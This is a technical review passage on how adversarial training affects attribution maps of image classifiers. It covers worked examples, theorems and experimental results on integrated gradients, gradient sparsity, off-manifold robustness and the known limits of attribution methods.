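Seibold, Samek and colleagues (2018), in *Accurate and Robust Neural Networks for Security Related Applications*, studied a task in which the relevant part of a portrait is known, whereas nobody knows which part a face recogniser ought to use. Their networks detect morphs, which blend photos of two people into one face that a recognition system may accept as either. They also made partial morphs, in which only the left eye, right eye, nose or mouth comes from the blend, so the evidence of forgery lies in that region.

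They trained VGG19 networks in four ways. They trained the naive version on genuine faces and complete morphs. For the second version, they added morphs with one altered region, and for the third, morphs with one to four altered regions. They trained the multiclass version first to identify which regions were altered, and then to separate morphs from genuine faces.

To locate the credit, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. They subtracted each pixel's average relevance, which removes credit that is always present, and discarded negative scores. Each cell gives the share of relevance on the altered region, followed by the percentage of such morphs the network detected:

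| Altered region | Naive | One region | One to four regions | Multiclass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left eye | 84%, 25% | 96%, 81% | 98%, 78% | 0%, 86% |
| Right eye | 91%, 21% | 92%, 89% | 92%, 74% | 0%, 93% |
| Nose | 47%, 14% | 97%, 79% | 92%, 73% | 19%, 90% |
| Mouth | 35%, 13% | 68%, 71% | 53%, 54% | 13%, 79% |

The shares add up to 100% over the four regions, so they exclude attribution on the cheeks. Struppek and colleagues instead divide by the attribution over the whole image.

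The shares make sense for the first three networks. Training on partial morphs moved credit to the altered nose or mouth, and the networks detected many more of these morphs. But the naive network put 84% of its relevance on an altered left eye and still missed three quarters of those morphs. This mismatch is partly because the researchers computed relevance only for images to which the network gave at least a 10% probability of being a morph, so a share describes how credit is divided within those images and doesn't measure how often the network responds.

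The multiclass network was the best at detecting partial morphs and the most resistant to adversarial examples made with a substitute network, yet it assigned almost no relevance to an altered eye. When the left eye was altered, 98% of the relevance fell on the right eye. Seibold and colleagues suggest that the network compares regions. One unit might respond to how well the left eye fits a certain kind of face, and another to how well the right eye fits it. If a later unit subtracts one response from the other, a mismatch produces a strong output, and the relevance goes to the eye that fits.

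Integrated gradients can do the same. Suppose *a* and *b* measure how well the genuine and the altered eye fit, and the network's forgery score is max(0, *a* − *b*). With *a* = 1, *b* = 0.1 and a baseline of zero for both, the gradients are 1 and −1 all along the path, so the genuine eye's attribution is 1 and the altered eye's is −0.1. The genuine eye gets 91% of the absolute attribution, although the forgery score is positive only because the altered eye doesn't fit. A region with a small share of the attribution can therefore still determine the output.

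None of these four networks had adversarial training, and the attribution method wasn't integrated gradients, so the figures don't apply to Struppek and colleagues' networks. The figures do show that changing the training can improve robustness while shifting attribution away from the region a person would name.

### A smile classifier

Shukla, Srikanth and colleagues (2024), in *Utilizing Adversarial Examples for Bias Mitigation and Accuracy Enhancement*, applied integrated gradients to a classifier that decides whether a person is smiling. Here too, people agree on the relevant region, the mouth. To make the classifier depend less on gender, the researchers slightly altered portraits to fool a gender classifier that shared all but its last layer with the smile classifier. They then trained the smile classifier further on the original and altered portraits.

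After this training, the credit in the example maps moved from the whole face towards the mouth. Accuracy on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, rose from 84.29% to 91.91% with the simpler of two attacks. Unlike ordinary adversarial training, the method uses perturbations that target gender rather than the smile, but both methods teach the network to keep its answer when someone adds a faint pattern to the image.

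Shukla and colleagues judged the maps by eye and didn't measure the mouth's share. The move towards the mouth could be another case of noise fading from the rest of the face, since a region that already has more real credit than its area predicts gains share when noise falls. The higher accuracy also complicates the comparison. The maps show the network only before and after ten extra epochs of training, or passes through the data. Maps from a network trained for ten more epochs on unaltered portraits would show whether the adversarial images caused the change. Measuring the mouth's signed contribution in all three networks would then show whether the smile score had come to depend more on the mouth or the rest of the map had only become less noisy.

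## Why does adversarial training produce cleaner maps?

Adversarial training could clean up a map by making the network stop using faint patterns. It could also leave the network's answers on natural images almost unchanged and only smooth out how those answers vary around each image. Only the first would change which features the network uses. In a one-layer network, the features provably change. For deeper networks, the best available theories explain why the gradients become cleaner but don't settle whether the features change too.

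### A network with one layer

Consider a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the pixels, ⟨*w*, *x*⟩, and predicts the label +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. Its loss is *g*(−*y*⟨*w*, *x*⟩), where *y* is the correct label and *g* is an increasing function such as log(1 + *e^z*). The further the sum lies on the correct side of zero, the smaller the loss.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can add a number δ_i between −ε and ε to each pixel, which changes *y*⟨*w*, *x*⟩ by the sum of the terms *y w_i* δ_i. No pixel's term depends on any other pixel's, so the attacker can make each one as negative as possible by choosing

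$$\delta_i = -\varepsilon\, y\, \mathrm{sgn}(w_i)$$

Each term is then −ε|*w_i*|. Together they lower *y*⟨*w*, *x*⟩ by ε‖*w*‖₁, where ‖*w*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The worst-case loss is therefore

$$g\left(\varepsilon \|w\|_1 - y\langle w, x\rangle\right)$$

Every nonzero weight now adds a penalty to the loss, whether or not it helps to predict the label. Chalasani and colleagues used this formula to work out which weights remain. They define the strength of a pixel as the average of *y x_i*, after shifting the pixel's values so that its averages in the two classes are opposite numbers. A pixel with a strength of 0.02 averages 0.02 in one class and −0.02 in the other. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.05 can turn the 0.02 into −0.03, so the pixel points to the wrong label. This makes it a non-robust feature in Ilyas and colleagues' sense. A pixel with a strength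 of 0.5 still averages 0.45 under the same attack.

Each training step moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. If a pixel is independent of the others once the label is fixed, and *g* is convex, the average change in a positive weight is at most

$$\eta\, \bar{g}' \left(a_i - \varepsilon\right)$$

where *a_i* is the pixel's strength, η is the step size and *ḡ′* is the average slope of *g*. The bound becomes exact as the weight approaches zero. If η*ḡ′* is 0.1, the changes per step near zero are:

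| Strength of the pixel | Standard training | Adversarial training, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | +0.002 | −0.003 |
| 0.5 | +0.05 | +0.045 |

Adversarial training reduces the weak pixel's weight from 0.03 to zero in about ten steps, while the strong pixel's weight grows almost as fast as before.

To see why this helps, suppose that a standard network gives one strong pixel a weight of 1 and a hundred weak pixels a weight of 0.04 each. The weak pixels' weights add up to 4, so they raise the average of *y*⟨*w*, *x*⟩ by 4 × 0.02 = 0.08, but an attacker can use them to lower it by 4 × 0.05 = 0.2. The strong pixel raises the average by 0.5, and an attacker can use it to lower the average by only 0.05.

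Chalasani and colleagues proved that, in a one-layer network, integrated gradients gives each pixel a share of the credit equal to its share of the change in the weighted sum. A pixel with a weight of zero therefore gets none. In the example, if every pixel differs from the baseline by the same amount, the hundred weak pixels together get 80% of the credit in the standard network and the strong pixel gets 20%. Once adversarial training has removed the weak weights, the strong pixel gets all the credit, so the map is cleaner because the network no longer uses the weak pixels.

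One-layer networks have another link between robustness and attribution. For a convex loss, the worst-case loss equals the ordinary loss plus a penalty on integrated gradients:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta, y) = L(x, y) + \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left\| \mathrm{IG}^{L}(x, x') \right\|_1$$

On the right-hand side, integrated gradients are computed for the loss instead of the class score, and the baseline *x′* is a slightly altered copy of the image. Under the worst attack, every pixel raises the loss, so no scores cancel and, by completeness, their absolute values add up to the total increase in loss. Adversarial training amounts to standard training with a penalty on large attributions. But the penalty applies to maps whose baseline is a near-copy of the image, whereas an ordinary map uses a distant black image as its baseline.

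These results don't transfer directly to photos, because the bound covers one training step, not the final weights, and neighbouring pixels in a photo are far from independent. Chalasani and colleagues allow for groups of related pixels by comparing ε with the group's weighted average strength, so a weak pixel can survive if its group is strong.

### The slopes that standard training leaves free

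A deep network's gradients can change even if its features don't. As *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) recounts, Srinivas and Fleuret showed in 2021 that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. The standard loss depends on the outputs at the training images, not on how the outputs vary around them.

Suppose a classifier's output includes a tiny ripple for each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture. Each ripple rises and falls by 0.001 and repeats whenever its colour value changes by 0.01. On an ordinary picture, the ripples mostly cancel and typically shift the output by only about 0.04. But each ripple's slope can reach 0.63, so a map of the gradient may show little besides the ripples. Integrated gradients average out the ripples that the path crosses, but a ripple whose crests run parallel to the path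 has the same slope all the way along it and stays in the map.

An attacker can exploit all the ripples at once to gain about 3, enough to change many predictions, so flattening them would reduce the adversarial training loss. This would clean up the map by changing the network's gradients, while leaving its answers on natural images almost unchanged.

Adversarial training doesn't remove all of this freedom. Adding the same function of the image to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged for every image, including altered ones, so it doesn't affect the adversarial training loss. Even in a robust network, the map of a single logit can therefore contain patterns that play no part in the classification. These patterns cancel in a map of the probability, or of the logit minus the average of the other logits.

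### Why the gradients become sparse

A theorem for networks with two layers makes the effect on gradients precise. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, consider functions of the form

$$f(x) = b_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i \max(0,\ w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

with *m* hidden neurons and the labels 0 and 1. They analyse a close relative of adversarial training, which adds two terms to the ordinary loss. One term charges for the furthest that an attacker could push the output in the wrong direction, which is up for images labelled 0 and down for images labelled 1. The other is weight decay, a common penalty on the squares of the weights.

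For some losses, the adversarial loss equals the ordinary loss plus a penalty for how far an attacker can push the output in the wrong direction. Suppose the loss is the absolute difference between output and label, and an image labelled 0 has an output of 0.1. If an attacker can raise the output to 0.3, the adversarial loss is 0.3, which is the ordinary loss of 0.1 plus a penalty of 0.2. For other losses, training with the penalty is only similar to adversarial training.

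When the budget is small, the network is almost linear within it, so the one-layer argument applies with the gradient in place of the weights. The attacker can push the output by about ε‖∇*f*(*x*)‖₁, or ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Lunk and colleagues prove what happens as the numbers of images and neurons grow and both penalties shrink towards zero. The best networks then approach, at least along a subsequence, a classifier that has the lowest possible expected loss and, among all such classifiers, the smallest value of

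$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1\, d\mu(x) + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal{B}}$$

The integral is the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient over the image distribution μ. The second part measures the complexity of *f* as the smallest weight decay penalty with which a network of unlimited width could compute it. α is the limiting ratio of the two penalties.

Penalising the ℓ1 norm favours sparse gradients. The gradients (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have the same Euclidean length, but their ℓ1 norms are 1 and 1.42. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget would gain equally from either, so the preference for sparseness is specific to ℓ∞ attacks.

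Lunk and colleagues illustrate this with points in a square. In the middle of the square, both labels are equally likely, so no class boundary there is more accurate than another. Standard training produced a very winding boundary through this area. Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget produced straighter lines, partly parallel to the axes, where only one coordinate affects the predicted class. With an ℓ2 budget, the lines were roughly diagonal.

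They also trained two-layer networks with 4,096 hidden neurons to tell frogs from ships in CIFAR-10. They measured how sparse the gradients were with the Hoyer index, which is 0 if all values are equally large and 1 if only one is nonzero. The index was about 0.12 after standard training, with or without weight decay, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 with the method from the theorem. The increase is modest, since 3,072 random numbers from a bell curve, as many as there are values in each gradient, would score about 0.21.

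In deeper networks, the index rose with the ℓ∞ budget on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With an ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, it fell slightly, although the networks became more robust. Networks trained against ℓ2 attacks also have recognisable gradients, so sparseness can't be what makes robust networks' gradients recognisable. The gradients became sparser and more structured for wrong classes too. Given a photo of a hummingbird, a robust ImageNet network produced a tidy map for "tennis ball", so a tidy map is not evidence that the picture contains anything typical of the class.

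### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers only plain gradients, and Lunk and colleagues leave integrated gradients to future work. The theorem assumes a loss that doesn't change too steeply with the output, and data on which a constant answer is never the best. Images must be able to occur anywhere in the region of possible inputs, with a density that varies continuously. Some function that such networks can approximate efficiently must reach the lowest expected loss. As the number *n* of images grows, the budget ε must also shrink slowly enough for (log *n*)^{3/2}/(ε√*n*) to approach zero. With the paper's example of ε = *n*^{−1/3}, this ratio is 5.7 for a thousand images and still 5.1 for a million, so real datasets are probably far from the limit.

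The vanishing budget matters most for the question of features, because it prevents the theorem from explaining why a network would drop non-robust ones. In the one-layer example, the pixel with a strength of 0.02 loses its weight at a budget of 0.05 but would keep it at 0.01. As the budget goes to zero, every useful pixel keeps its weight. The theorem therefore describes a classifier that keeps every useful feature and has the smallest gradients it can have while doing so.

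With the usual cross-entropy loss, only one function is optimal as the perturbation budget approaches zero. Its output at each point is the logarithm of the odds between the two labels. Standard training that reached the lowest expected loss would learn the same function, with the same gradients. The differences between real networks must therefore come from limited data and from budgets well above zero.

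An experiment at a realistic budget supports the mechanism all the same. If adversarial training works mainly by shrinking the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, then penalising that norm directly should do nearly as well. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, added such a penalty, applied to the gradient of the loss, when training an image transformer on unaltered ImageNet photos:

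| Training | Unaltered photos | Under attack, ℓ∞ budget 4/255 | Correlation of map with edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.19% | 0% | −0.45 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 51.58% | +0.56 |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 56.12% | +0.56 |

The penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training without using any altered images. Its maps of plain gradients followed the edges in the photo as closely as those from adversarial training, although the penalty doesn't refer to edges. Both methods lowered accuracy on unaltered photos by about seven points, which smoothing the gradients alone would not necessarily have done. Some of that loss may come from giving up useful faint patterns, and some from the added difficulty of training.

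The penalty works only if the gradient at an image is similar to the gradients at nearby images. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) proves that a small loss gradient guarantees robustness if it also varies slowly. In networks built from max(0, *z*), the gradients can change abruptly. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues applied the penalty to such a network, a ResNet-50, its accuracy under attack was 6.82%. Replacing max(0, *z*) with a smooth function raised this to 30.00%, close to the 32.64% that adversarial training achieved with the same smooth function.

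### Changes that leave the set of natural images

A sparse gradient could still consist of scattered dots. To explain why robust networks' gradients resemble objects, *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* starts from the fact that natural images are a tiny fraction of all possible grids of pixels. The paper treats them as a thin, curved surface, called a manifold, in the space of all grids. Some small changes to a photo, such as turning a head slightly, stay on the surface and produce another plausible photo. Most changes, such as adding random speckle, lead off it.

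A network is off-manifold robust if changes that lead off the surface account for little of its response to noise. For a small amount of random noise *u*, this share is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(x+u_{\text{off}}) - f(x)\right)^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(x+u) - f(x)\right)^2\right]} \approx \frac{\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}$$

where *u*_off is the part of the noise at right angles to the surface, and ∇_off *f* is the same part of the gradient. The right side follows because a small change *u* moves the output by about ∇*f* · *u*. Suppose the gradient has a length of 3 along the surface and 4 at right angles to it. The share is then 16/25, or 64%. If training shortens the perpendicular part to 1, the share falls to 10%, and the gradient points almost entirely towards other plausible images.

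The equivalence is close to a restatement, as both sides measure how much of the gradient leads off the surface. The substantial claim is that robust training shrinks that part first. A penalty on the squared length of the gradient splits in two:

$$\lambda\|\nabla f\|^2 = \lambda\|\nabla_{\text{on}} f\|^2 + \lambda\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|^2$$

A network needs some slope along the surface where the training photos lie, or it would give every photo the same label. No training photos lie off the surface, so the network needs no slope perpendicular to it, and training can shrink that part without losing accuracy. Shrinking the slope along the surface eventually lowers accuracy. The researchers offer this as an argument and say they have no rigorous theory of why robust training has this effect.

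They tested it on CIFAR-10 networks with three methods: a gradient penalty, randomised smoothing and adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget. A second network, trained to compress and rebuild images, provided an estimate of the surface around each picture. As they made training more demanding, the networks passed through three regimes:

| Regime | Response to changes off the surface | Response to changes along it | Accuracy | Gradients |
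|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High at first, then falling | Roughly constant | High | Noisy |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Low | Roughly constant | Fairly high | Most recognisable |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Falling | Falling steeply | Less recognisable |

The middle regime is named after the Bayes optimal classifier, the best possible classifier given perfect knowledge of how the images arise. In the last regime, the network doesn't respond even to changes that turn one natural image into another, which explains why recognisability peaked at an intermediate level of robustness. The results were similar for all three methods, which fits Kaur and colleagues' finding that recognisable gradients don't require adversarial training.

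Recognisable gradients should also leave out the background. The paper proves that a Bayes optimal classifier's gradients are zero in any part of the image that carries no information about the label. In a test on MNIST digits with a letter "A" added as a distraction, the standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and this contrast was much stronger in the robust network. But if the background correlates with the label, as grass does with cows, even the best possible classifier for that dataset will use it, so its gradients may highlight spurious features.

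### How much of this is a change of features?

As networks went from weak to Bayes-aligned robustness, their gradients became recognisable while their response to changes along the surface stayed roughly constant. This suggests that much of the clean-up comes from networks responding less to changes that natural images never undergo. A network could become insensitive to those changes and still label every natural photo as before.

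That can't be the whole explanation. In Ilyas and colleagues' experiment, networks trained on mislabelled images learned from faint perturbations and then classified ordinary pictures well above chance. They could not have learned anything about ordinary pictures if those perturbations had led entirely off the surface of natural images. Some of the patterns that fool a standard network must therefore occur in natural images and help to predict the label. This is compatible with a constant overall response along the surface, because a network can respond less to faint texture and more to shape without changing the total.

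*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) studies the set of all inputs that a network classifies as a given concept. For CLIP, a network that matches pictures with descriptions, samples from the set for "a photo of a bedroom" all look like noise. The paper attributes adversarial examples to these sets having far too many dimensions, and finds that more robust networks have sets with fewer dimensions. This finding is compatible with off-manifold robustness if robust networks ignore unnatural changes only when the changes are small. A network that also ignored large ones should accept more unnatural inputs, which would give its sets more dimensions.

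Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, use robust networks to help explain standard ones. They gradually change a picture until a standard classifier gives it another label, and keep the changes natural by measuring each step in the intermediate layers of a robust network. On three image datasets, this worked better than earlier methods, including one that measured the steps in a standard classifier's features. The result suggests that robust networks differ from standard ones in their internal features as well as in their input gradients. The study builds on the earlier findings on robust gradients but doesn't test why they hold.

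### Do recognisable gradients make a network robust?

If recognisable gradients are only a by-product of robustness, training a network to have them won't necessarily make it robust. For a linear classifier without a constant term, the two properties are the same. The shortest Euclidean change that moves an image *x* to the boundary between the classes has length |⟨*w*, *x*⟩|/‖*w*‖₂, which is also Etmann and colleagues' measure of alignment, with *w* as the gradient. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) uses this standard distance formula in its proof that classifiers with aligned gradients are robust.

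Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, put the question to deep networks. They trained on unaltered images only, with an added reward for pointing each class's gradient in a chosen direction *g*:

$$\text{loss} = L(x, y) + \lambda \sum_{c} \left[1 - \cos\left(\nabla f_c(x),\ g(x, c)\right)\right]$$

The simplest choice of *g* for the class "truck" is the direction from the image to some picture of a truck. The most elaborate comes from a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. It takes the direction that makes the image more typical of trucks, and subtracts the direction that makes it more typical of images in general. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the accuracies were:

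| Training | Unaltered images | ℓ2 budget 0.5 | ℓ∞ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Towards one arbitrary picture per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Towards the class's average picture | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Towards the nearest picture of the class | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Direction from the diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
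| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

Every choice of direction made the network much more robust, and the best came close to adversarial training under ℓ2 attacks. A larger λ made the gradients more recognisable and the network more robust. So the connection also holds in the other direction, at least in these experiments: training a network to have recognisable gradients makes it more robust. This is unsurprising because the gradient determines how the network responds to a small enough change in the image. If the gradients at and around an image contain no faint patterns, an attacker has none to exploit.

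Accuracy on unaltered images fell by 12 to 15 points, more than with adversarial training. The network probably lost some useful patterns, since its accuracy should not have fallen if the reward had made the gradients cleaner and changed nothing else. But a vision transformer trained from scratch with the diffusion model's directions reached 85.75% accuracy, compared with 80.51% for the standard transformer, and classified 61.02% of images correctly under ℓ2 attacks. So robustness and accuracy don't always conflict, although the standard transformer was a weak baseline.

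Training all the gradients to resemble one arbitrary image of a truck gave most of the robustness, even though that image has little to do with what a person would notice in a particular photo. Perhaps the gradients only need to be free of fine speckle, whether or not they are recognisable. Training them to resemble smooth but meaningless patterns would test this.

*Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) studies attacks that reconstruct a network's training images, and aligns gradients with an estimate of the surface of natural images. Networks whose gradients lay closer to this surface were more vulnerable to the attacks. The privacy risk of robust networks may therefore come partly from the same property that makes their gradients recognisable.

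Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did not even need a picture of the class. They trained an ImageNet transformer to have gradients that match a map of the photo's edges, without penalising the size of the gradients. Accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 35.02%, about 60% of what adversarial training achieved, and accuracy on unaltered photos was 76.80%. The researchers conclude that gradients' resemblance to the image directly causes robustness. But their edge map covers the whole photo and ignores the label, so it includes both a bird's beak and the fence behind the bird. A network can thus gain much of its robustness from gradients that trace everything in the picture, including things unrelated to the class.

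## When does an attribution map fail to show what a network uses?

An attribution map scores locations in an image, so the attribution on an eye could come from the eye's colour, its shape or a faint texture there. The texture can even give the eye a larger share of the attribution than a visible property would.

Suppose that an eye consists of four pixels with brightnesses of 0.51, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.49, and that the baseline is black. One network adds up the brightnesses and halves the sum. Another computes 25 × (0.51 − 0.49 + 0.51 − 0.49), which measures only the slight alternation between neighbours. Both get 1 from the eye, and suppose that both also get 1 from the skin, with no negative scores there:

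| | Network using brightness | Network using texture |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel scores in the eye | 0.255, 0.245, 0.255, 0.245 | 12.75, −12.25, 12.75, −12.25 |
| Signed total | 1 | 1 |
| Absolute total | 1 | 50 |
| Eye's share of absolute attribution | 50% | 98% |
| Largest effect of changing each eye pixel by 0.02 | 0.04 | 2 |

A change of 0.02, about 5 of the 255 brightness steps, turns the texture network's +1 into −1. This network therefore relies on a non-robust feature, yet nearly all of its attribution falls on the eye. The alternating signs would be visible in the full map, but not in the eye's share of the attribution.

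### Patterns that every logit shares

Adding the same function of the image to every logit changes the logits' gradients but not the classification. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, derive this from the softmax formula. If someone adds *g*(*x*) to every logit, the probability of class *c* becomes

$$\frac{e^{f_c(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)+g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\,e^{f_c(x)}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}} = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}$$

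Adding the same function *g*(*x*) to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because the factor *e*^{*g*(*x*)} cancels. But it adds the gradient of *g* to each logit's gradient and, since integrated gradients is linear, the attribution map of *g* to each logit's map.

Suppose the map for an actor's logit puts 3 units of attribution on the eyes and 1 on the rest of the face. If *g* depends only on the wall's brightness and adds 12 units to the map, the eyes' share falls from 75% to 19%, although the network recognises the actor exactly as before.

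Maps of the probability don't have this problem, because the original and altered networks give equal probabilities at every point between the baseline and the image. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows this with an altered VGG19, using maps computed at its last convolutional layer. The maps of its logits highlighted the upper left corner regardless of the picture, but the alteration didn't change the maps of its probabilities.

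Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a large shared function. For each image, the gradient of the loss with respect to the last-layer weights of class *c* is proportional to *p_c* − *y_c*, where *p_c* is the class's probability and *y_c* is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These differences sum to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent never changes the average of the classes' weights, and weight decay shrinks that average towards zero. Subtracting the average logit removes whatever is left, so it would be a sensible check on comparisons that explain logits, such as Bhusal and colleagues'.

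Probabilities also have a drawback, because a feature can be evidence for a class, in the sense that it raises the class's logit, and still lower the class's probability. Suppose that "cat" and "dog" start with equal logits, and a patch of fur adds 1 to "cat" and 2 to "dog". The probability of "cat" then falls from 50% to 27%. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, call such a feature a weak positive contributor and prove that its attribution for the probability is negative. Using probabilities also does not protect against tiny ripples that change a network's gradients while barely affecting its outputs. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that even the gradients of the loss can differ greatly between networks with nearly equal losses.

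Logit gradients can be arbitrary, yet they often resemble the object. To explain this, Srinivas and Fleuret suggest treating *e*^{*f_c*(*x*)} as an unscaled estimate of how common the image *x* is among images of class *c*. The gradient of the logit then points towards images more typical of the class. When they trained CIFAR-100 networks to improve this estimate, the gradients became more structured, though accuracy fell from 78.01% to 72.20%. They conjecture that adversarial training has a similar effect, but didn't test this. If they are right, a robust network's map for "robin" could show a beak because robins have beaks, even if the beak doesn't help the network tell robins from sparrows.

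### Different networks with identical maps

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) discusses a more general limit, which remains even when the right output is explained. A theorem published by Bilodeau and colleagues in 2024 applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear, as integrated gradients is. It shows that for some questions about a network, no rule that uses only the map from such a method can be guaranteed to do better than guessing.

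The idea behind it fits in a few lines. Take any network *F* and a pixel with a value of 0 in the baseline and 0.8 in the image. Now add a function of that pixel alone:

$$h(x_j) = -5\,x_j\,(x_j - 0.8)$$

The function *h* is a bump that equals zero at both ends of the path, so by completeness its scores sum to zero. The other pixels don't affect *h*, so their scores are zero, and pixel *j*'s score must be zero too. By linearity, *F* and *F* + *h* have the same map. But the slope of *h* at 0.8 is −4. If *F* has a slope of 1 there, *F* + *h* has a slope of −3, so brightening the pixel slightly raises *F* but lowers *F* + *h*.

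Any rule for reading the map must give the same answer for both networks. For example, the rule "a positive score means that brightening the pixel raises the output" will be right about one network and wrong about the other. A rule that sometimes answers at random doesn't help either. If it gives the answer "raises" 80% of the time for *F*, it also gives that answer 80% of the time for *F* + *h*, where it is wrong. In the worst case, a rule's rate of correct answers for networks with the effect and its rate for networks without it add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

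Besides completeness and linearity, the theorem requires a set of possible networks rich enough to include functions with such bumps, a condition neural networks easily meet. The question must concern how the output behaves near the image. The rule must use only the map, and its guarantee must hold for every network in the set. Integrated gradients may still give useful answers for typical trained networks, but a reader needs some further reason to believe that the network at hand isn't one of the misleading ones. For the question about brightness, Bilodeau and colleagues would advise skipping the map, brightening the pixel and running the network again.

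Researchers have drawn different lessons from the theorem. Taimeskhanov and Garreau attribute it to very general assumptions and blame the axioms for other problems. They prove that any method that is complete and linear, gives unused pixels no credit and doesn't react too strongly to changes in the network satisfies

$$\phi(x) = \nabla F(x_0) \odot (x - x') + \text{remainder}, \qquad \|\text{remainder}\| \le \frac{L\,d\,M}{2}$$

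Here *x*₀ is any point in the input space, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, *d* is the number of colour values, *M* is the largest curvature of the network and *L* limits how strongly the map reacts. If the network is nearly linear, all such methods give nearly the same map. Their maps may then trace edges, as gradient times input tends to do. But the bound is loose for images. With 3,072 colour values, *L* = 1 and a curvature of only 0.01, it allows a remainder of 15.

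*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attribution can fail even for simple functions if they contain a group of correlated features, and proves a positive result for methods that score groups instead of single features. Adding up integrated gradients inside the outline of an eye isn't such a method, because it scores the pixels separately before grouping them. Another option is to give up the axioms. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method for language models, is neither complete nor linear, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but that alone doesn't make its scores accurate.

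*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that when features vary together, as neighbouring pixels do, equally good models from separate training runs can rank them in opposite orders. A single ranking therefore cannot be faithful to all of these models unless it leaves some features unranked. This is another reason to compare several networks of each kind before concluding that adversarial training caused a difference in their maps.

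Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) give the most relevant reply for robust networks in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They ask how much an explanation narrows down the functions a network might be computing. They start with all the functions that give the right output for one image, then keep only those that also have the observed explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex than the first, meaning its members are less able to fit random labels.

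If we know only that a function is differentiable, its gradient at an image isn't informative, because the function's value a short distance away could be almost anything. The gradient becomes informative if we also know that the function has small gradients and low curvature. Suppose the slope at the image is 1. If the slope can change by at most 0.1 per unit of distance, it is still at least 0.9 one unit away. If it can change by 1,000 per unit, it may reach zero within a thousandth of a unit.

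Adversarial training pushes networks towards small, slowly changing gradients, so a gradient should reveal more about a robust network than about a standard one. Günther and colleagues note that this is consistent with people being able to interpret the gradients of robust image classifiers, but they analyse tabular data and leave images to future work. Their result is also for plain gradients, so it may not apply to integrated gradients.

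### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

If an attribution map reflects what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues, proposes two tests based on this idea. One compares a trained network's map with that of an untrained network of the same design. The other compares it with the map of a network trained on randomly shuffled labels.

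A gradual version of the first test randomises the layers one at a time, from last to first. In an example from the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), which uses a photo of a bird, the plain gradient changed a lot, but the bird's outline stayed visible throughout in maps of gradient times input. Integrated gradients similarly multiplies gradients by the image's difference from the baseline. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) lists it among the methods that fail these tests.

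With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives the black background of a handwritten digit a score of zero whatever the network's weights are, so even an untrained network's map shows the digit's silhouette. That doesn't make the scores inside the silhouette wrong, and it can be hard to decide whether a method has failed. The review *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two methods fully passed, though some of the others produced maps that looked alike but differed on numerical measures.

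*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the randomisation test depend on the images. It uses pictures that contain two objects, with one network trained to recognise the first object and another trained to recognise the second, so the correct map should move from one object to the other. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both passed this version. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, had failed the original tests, so good methods can fail the randomisation test along with bad ones. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shows that maps can also depend on how the pixels are encoded. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros give different maps if pixel values run from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, even when the predictions are identical.

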